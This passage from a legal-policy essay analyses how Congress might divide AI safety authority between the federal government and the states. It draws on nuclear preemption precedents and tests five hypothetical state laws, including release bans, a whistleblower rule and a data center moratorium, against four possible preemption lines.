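Scholars and advocates writing about AI and the states argue mainly about lines drawn by target and lists of subjects. Ball and Rozenshtein, Fu and Phillips-Robins, and Bullock do not propose dividing authority by a state's motive. The arguments below for and against a motive line are therefore inferences from the nuclear cases, except where a writer is named.

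### The case for a motive line

A motive line would let states keep using their ordinary powers for ordinary reasons. States regulate insurance, electricity, land use and employment, all of which affect AI companies. Suppose a state makes insurers set aside more money against losses caused by AI, and the insurers then refuse to cover a developer until it adds safeguards. Under an effect line, the developer could argue that the state had changed a safety decision, the same argument that defeated New York's law on radioactive discharges. Under a motive line, the insurance rule would be valid because the state wanted insurers to be able to pay claims.

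A line drawn by motive is also simple to apply if courts accept the avowed purpose. A judge reads the preamble and the committee report, then checks that the law's terms fit that purpose. A line drawn by effect requires evidence about how developers make safety decisions, and that evidence could soon be out of date. But the motive test is no longer simple if courts look for the actual motive, as the trial over Vermont Yankee showed.

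A third argument, from White's opinion, is that Congress can deal with states that misuse their authority. Congress has sometimes done this quickly. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced state labeling rules with a much weaker standard. But in that case experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and the industry was worried because about half the states had similar proposals pending. Experts don't agree as broadly about the risks of frontier AI.

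Ball and Rozenshtein think it would be a mistake to preempt state laws only after they become a problem, because companies make AI investments years in advance and even a short delay could be costly. There is also reason to doubt that Congress would act. Gabriel Weinberg points out in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that Congress has never passed a general privacy law for the internet. Weinberg uses this to defend state laws, but it also weakens the case for any line that relies on Congress to correct abuses.

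### The case against it

A line drawn by motive penalizes legislatures that state their fears openly. The findings in California's and New York's AI laws would be the best evidence against those laws, so the next state to legislate would leave such findings out.

States might also write worse laws. Suppose a state wants to know when a model escapes its developer's control. To make the law look economic, the legislature might require reports only of incidents that cause large financial losses. A developer that caught an escaped model before it did any damage would not have to report it. California did not have this problem in 1976, because its moratorium would have been much the same whether the legislature feared leaking waste or the cost of closing plants early.

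If courts look behind the stated purpose, sponsors' speeches become evidence. A developer could use a senator's press release about biological weapons to challenge an insurance law. During debate, the bill's opponents could ask its sponsor whether it would make AI safer. Answering yes would help the developer's lawyers, and answering no might lose votes. Committees would also have a reason not to invite scientists to testify about AI's dangers.

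Courts can avoid this second problem by accepting a law's stated purpose, but that gives legislatures even more reason to put a safe purpose in the preamble. These drawbacks might be acceptable if states and the federal government already divided authority over AI as they did over nuclear power in 1983.

### What would replace the utility commission and the NRC

The comparison with nuclear power is partly persuasive. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress considered federal expertise essential for nuclear power, and they see a similar need in AI for model development and extreme risks. Both technologies also raise economic questions that a state can consider without judging how likely a disaster is, such as, for AI, who pays for data centers' electricity.

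But in 1983 the states already had settled authority over power plants. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted Justice Brandeis, who called the right to run a public utility a "special privilege" that a state could grant or withhold as it pleased (205). Quoting an earlier decision, the Court also noted that a utility often needs approval for things that "a business regulated in less detail" could do freely. An AI developer is the less regulated kind of business and does not need a state commission to certify that the public needs another model.

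A clause like section 271 in an AI statute could preserve the states' authority over the power supply and land for data centers, and over insurance and employment. It would protect a state that refused to allow a data center, but it would not give the state an economic power to keep a model out. States can ban dangerous products under their general police powers, but a federal AI safety statute might remove that power because it concerns safety.

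Justice White declined to look for California's true motive partly because states have settled power over electricity, and California could have refused each new plant anyway. A state that banned the release of AI models would usually have no other way to reach the same result, so a court would have less reason to accept an economic purpose stated in the preamble and more reason to examine legislators' speeches, as the Second Circuit did in *Entergy*.

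The NRC also has no clear counterpart for AI. It had judged that utilities could safely keep building reactors, but no federal body has made a similar judgment about developers continuing to release frontier models.

The closest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models for national security risks. Bullock also describes a White House order for a program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. But the program is voluntary, so a good result would not be a license. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 come closer to a binding safety judgment, but the government restricted one model with them and did not declare any others safe.

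The Senate bill under negotiation in September might create a closer equivalent. According to Stan, the government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. If an agency had to approve every model, a state ban based on safety would contradict its approval, much as a nuclear moratorium based on safety would contradict the NRC. If the agency could only block models, it might leave one unblocked because it had found the model safe or because it had never reviewed it, and if it had never reviewed the model, a state ban based on safety would not contradict any federal finding.

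### A plant in one state and a model used in all of them

A nuclear plant is built in one state. If that state refuses it, other states can still build the same kind of plant, although they may lose some of the refused plant's benefits, such as cleaner air. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model in California and offer it everywhere.

In the *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), prepared for a House subcommittee, the University of Texas law fellow argues that frontier AI development is a national matter because developers cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so a change they make for one state affects the model that everyone uses. The obvious objection is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, even though many of those pigs came from other states. Frazier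 answers that "a pig is a pig," whereas a model trained to meet one state's rules will differ from a model trained to meet another's. Ball and Rozenshtein add that most leading developers are in California, whose legislators could make decisions for Americans who cannot vote for them.

This argument is strong against state rules on training. It is weaker against a ban on release, because a company could keep its model out of one state and offer it in the rest. That would be much harder with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and copy. The argument has little force against a duty to publish a safety framework, because publication gives people in other states more information without changing the model they use.

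Geography also gives states a reason to regulate. A state can avoid most of the risk of a reactor accident by refusing to have reactors nearby, but Illinois cannot protect its residents from a dangerous model by refusing to host the company that trains it.

Frazier does not discuss lines drawn by motive, but the same facts count against them. If purpose were the only test, a state could impose a training rule on the whole country by giving an economic reason for it. A court could strike down another state's rule because that state had mentioned safety, even if the rule affected only its own residents.

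### Five laws under four lines

Suppose states pass these five laws:

- Large developers must publish a safety framework, though they need not follow it. The state says it wants to prevent catastrophes.
- Nobody may release a new frontier model in the state until a federal body approves a method for keeping such models under human control. The state again says it wants to prevent catastrophes.
- Another state passes the same release ban but says that insurers refuse to cover losses caused by frontier models, leaving residents and businesses to pay.
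- AI developers may not punish any employee who warns officials about a danger to the public. The state says it wants early warning of disasters.
- The state will not permit new large data centers until its regulators find that they will not raise household electricity bills.

The Congressional Research Service explains that courts combine purpose and effect in nuclear cases, but the table applies each test separately to show how they differ. The subject list is assumed to cover the three topics in the FRONTIER Act.

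| State law | Avowed purpose | Effect | Target | Subject list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework | Void | Probably valid | Unclear | Void |
| Release ban to prevent catastrophes | Void | Void | Void | Valid |
| Release ban because of uninsurable losses | Probably valid | Void | Void | Valid |
| Whistleblower rule | Void | Valid | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| Data center moratorium | Valid | Probably valid | Valid | Valid |

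The duty to publish a safety framework would probably survive a line drawn by effect, because a developer can comply without changing its models. It fails under the subject list because that list includes disclosure about catastrophic risk.

The result under a target line depends on how Congress words it. The invented law applies only to developers, and the framework describes how they test and release models, but the state is regulating what they publish. Many proposals with a target line spare "generally applicable" laws. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, says experts disagree about what the phrase means in AI preemption. LawAI expects California's SB 53 would not qualify, because its requirements apply specifically to AI companies. The invented law would not qualify for the same reason, but that alone would not make it void. A court would still have to decide whether publishing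 a framework is part of developing a model.

The two release bans have the same operative words, and only the line drawn by avowed purpose separates them. The insurance argument resembles the one California won with in 1983. Insurers may be unable to price AI losses until a federal body has approved a way to control the models, just as nobody could estimate the cost of waste disposal without an approved method.

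The result is still uncertain, because the losses would come from the same disasters that worry the first state. A similar economic argument did not save Utah's rules on the cost of nuclear accidents. The second state's best answer is that it is responding to insurers' decisions and has not judged for itself how dangerous the models are.

Both release bans fail under a line drawn by effect because they apply to a model that may already exist, when the developer is deciding whether it is safe enough for the public. The state would be directly overriding that decision. A nuclear moratorium would probably survive because it applies before a utility builds anything.

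Both bans survive under the subject list because release is not on it. A state could therefore forbid a model altogether but could not require its developer to publish a safety framework. Congress could avoid this odd result by adding release to the list.

**The whistleblower rule.** This law fails only under the avowed-purpose line. If the state replaced its preamble with one about fair treatment at work, the law would probably survive, even though companies and employees would have the same duties and rights. It survives under the effect line, as Vera English's claim did, because any effect on safety decisions is indirect. Under a target line, the developer could object that the law singles out AI companies, but it regulates how they treat employees, not how they train models. The subject list covers incident reports that the state requires from the developer, not reports by employees.

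**The data center moratorium** is the closest of the five to California's nuclear moratorium, because the state is using its authority over electricity and land. It might leave a company with less computing power, but the company could build in another state and would not have to change its safety standards.

A line drawn only by motive could put this law at risk if its sponsors said they also wanted to slow the development of dangerous AI. The law would probably fare better under current nuclear doctrine, because under *Virginia Uranium* a court could treat the sponsors' purpose as irrelevant if the federal AI statute left electricity for data centers to the states.

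The motive line does worst on these five laws. A state can save a release ban or a whistleblower rule from preemption by changing its preamble, without changing anyone's duties under it. The effect and target lines avoid this problem, but each leaves courts with a difficult question about how a law works or what it regulates. A subject list can also produce bad results, but Congress can foresee most of them when it writes the list.

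### What scholars and advocates propose

People who want more federal control usually prefer to draw the line by target. Ball and Rozenshtein distinguish rules on AI models, rules on particular uses of AI, and general rules on conduct that apply with or without AI. They would preempt mainly the rules on models, because they think models need national standards, as electrical outlets do. They also doubt that California could hire enough qualified staff, and note that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence. They admit that the categories overlap, so even a narrow federal law would probably displace some state rules on uses and conduct.

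Frazier would likewise leave the uses of AI to the states, which could punish unfair practices, set rules for government purchases and require disclosure in particular settings. But Frazier also argues that states cannot regulate frontier models even when Congress has done nothing, whereas the presumption from *Rice* favors state authority.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would by implication let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. Under the bill, those agencies would help develop voluntary best practices. That seems unlikely to close the field to the states, because a statute can do that only if it regulates private companies, which voluntary practices do not do.

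Fu and Phillips-Robins are more cautious. They think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, where a company spends heavily once and then sells much the same product everywhere. They suggest starting with a division between development and deployment. But they wrote in September 2025 that conflicting state rules had not yet become a serious problem. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, most on narrow matters such as fake sexual images or political advertising. The three frontier AI laws passed since then are so similar that they add few real conflicts. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn that a single federal regulator could become a bottleneck for new technology.

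American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the June draft raises questions about where the line between development and deployment falls and whether the draft's preemption leaves enough room for other AI rules.

Bullock wants Congress to preempt state law one issue at a time. He would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replacing state rules on the same topics, which would draw the line by subject. He thinks the federal government is much better equipped than Illinois to run a complicated auditing program. But state AI laws have been easier to pass than federal ones, and he worries that broad preemption would block laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029 as the risks grow.

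There is some evidence that a subject list can attract wider support than a target line. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, opposed the June draft because it thought the preemption clause reached too far. Capitol Releases reports that the group endorsed the FRONTIER Act after the sponsors narrowed the clause. The bill still appeals to people who want uniform rules. Representative Scott Peters, in another statement on Capitol Releases, praised it for offering clear standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

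A subject list works less well if Congress names a danger instead of duties. According to the National Law Review, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a separate federal proposal, would preempt state laws on frontier developers' "management of catastrophic risk." A court applying that phrase to the ban on uninsurable models might have to decide whether the state was managing catastrophic risk or protecting people's finances, which would make the state's purpose matter again. Congress could reduce this problem by listing what states may not require, such as audits or permission to release a model.

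### A federal minimum standard

Congress could avoid drawing any of the four lines by setting minimum requirements and letting states add stricter ones. Three members of the House proposed this in November 2026, in an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of the sponsors, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors were still taking advice on the text.

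Under a statute like this, all five invented laws would probably stand, whatever reasons the states gave. Even under a release ban, a developer with federal permission to release a model could obey both state and federal law by keeping it out of that state.

The developer might then argue that the ban obstructed Congress's objectives. Rassenfoss (2021), in a law journal note on *Virginia Uranium*, concluded that the Supreme Court was unlikely to welcome such claims. The Court's membership has changed since then, but the argument would be hard to make in any court if Congress had invited the states to go further.

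Weinberg supports a federal minimum for risks to human survival, national security and people across state borders. Weinberg argues that several regulators working in parallel will notice problems that a single one would miss, and that the cost of following several states' rules is trivial for the largest AI companies. That is a good answer to complaints about publishing and reporting, but not to Frazier's objection to rules on training, where the main harm could be a worse or later model for people in every state.

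Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum for disclosure and keeping control of training for itself. It could also copy its compromise on car emissions. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that in 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California, which already had its own, seek a waiver. Carmakers could meet two standards but not more. A similar arrangement would spare AI developers from 50 sets of training rules, although a company that trained only one model for the whole country would probably have to follow the stricter set.
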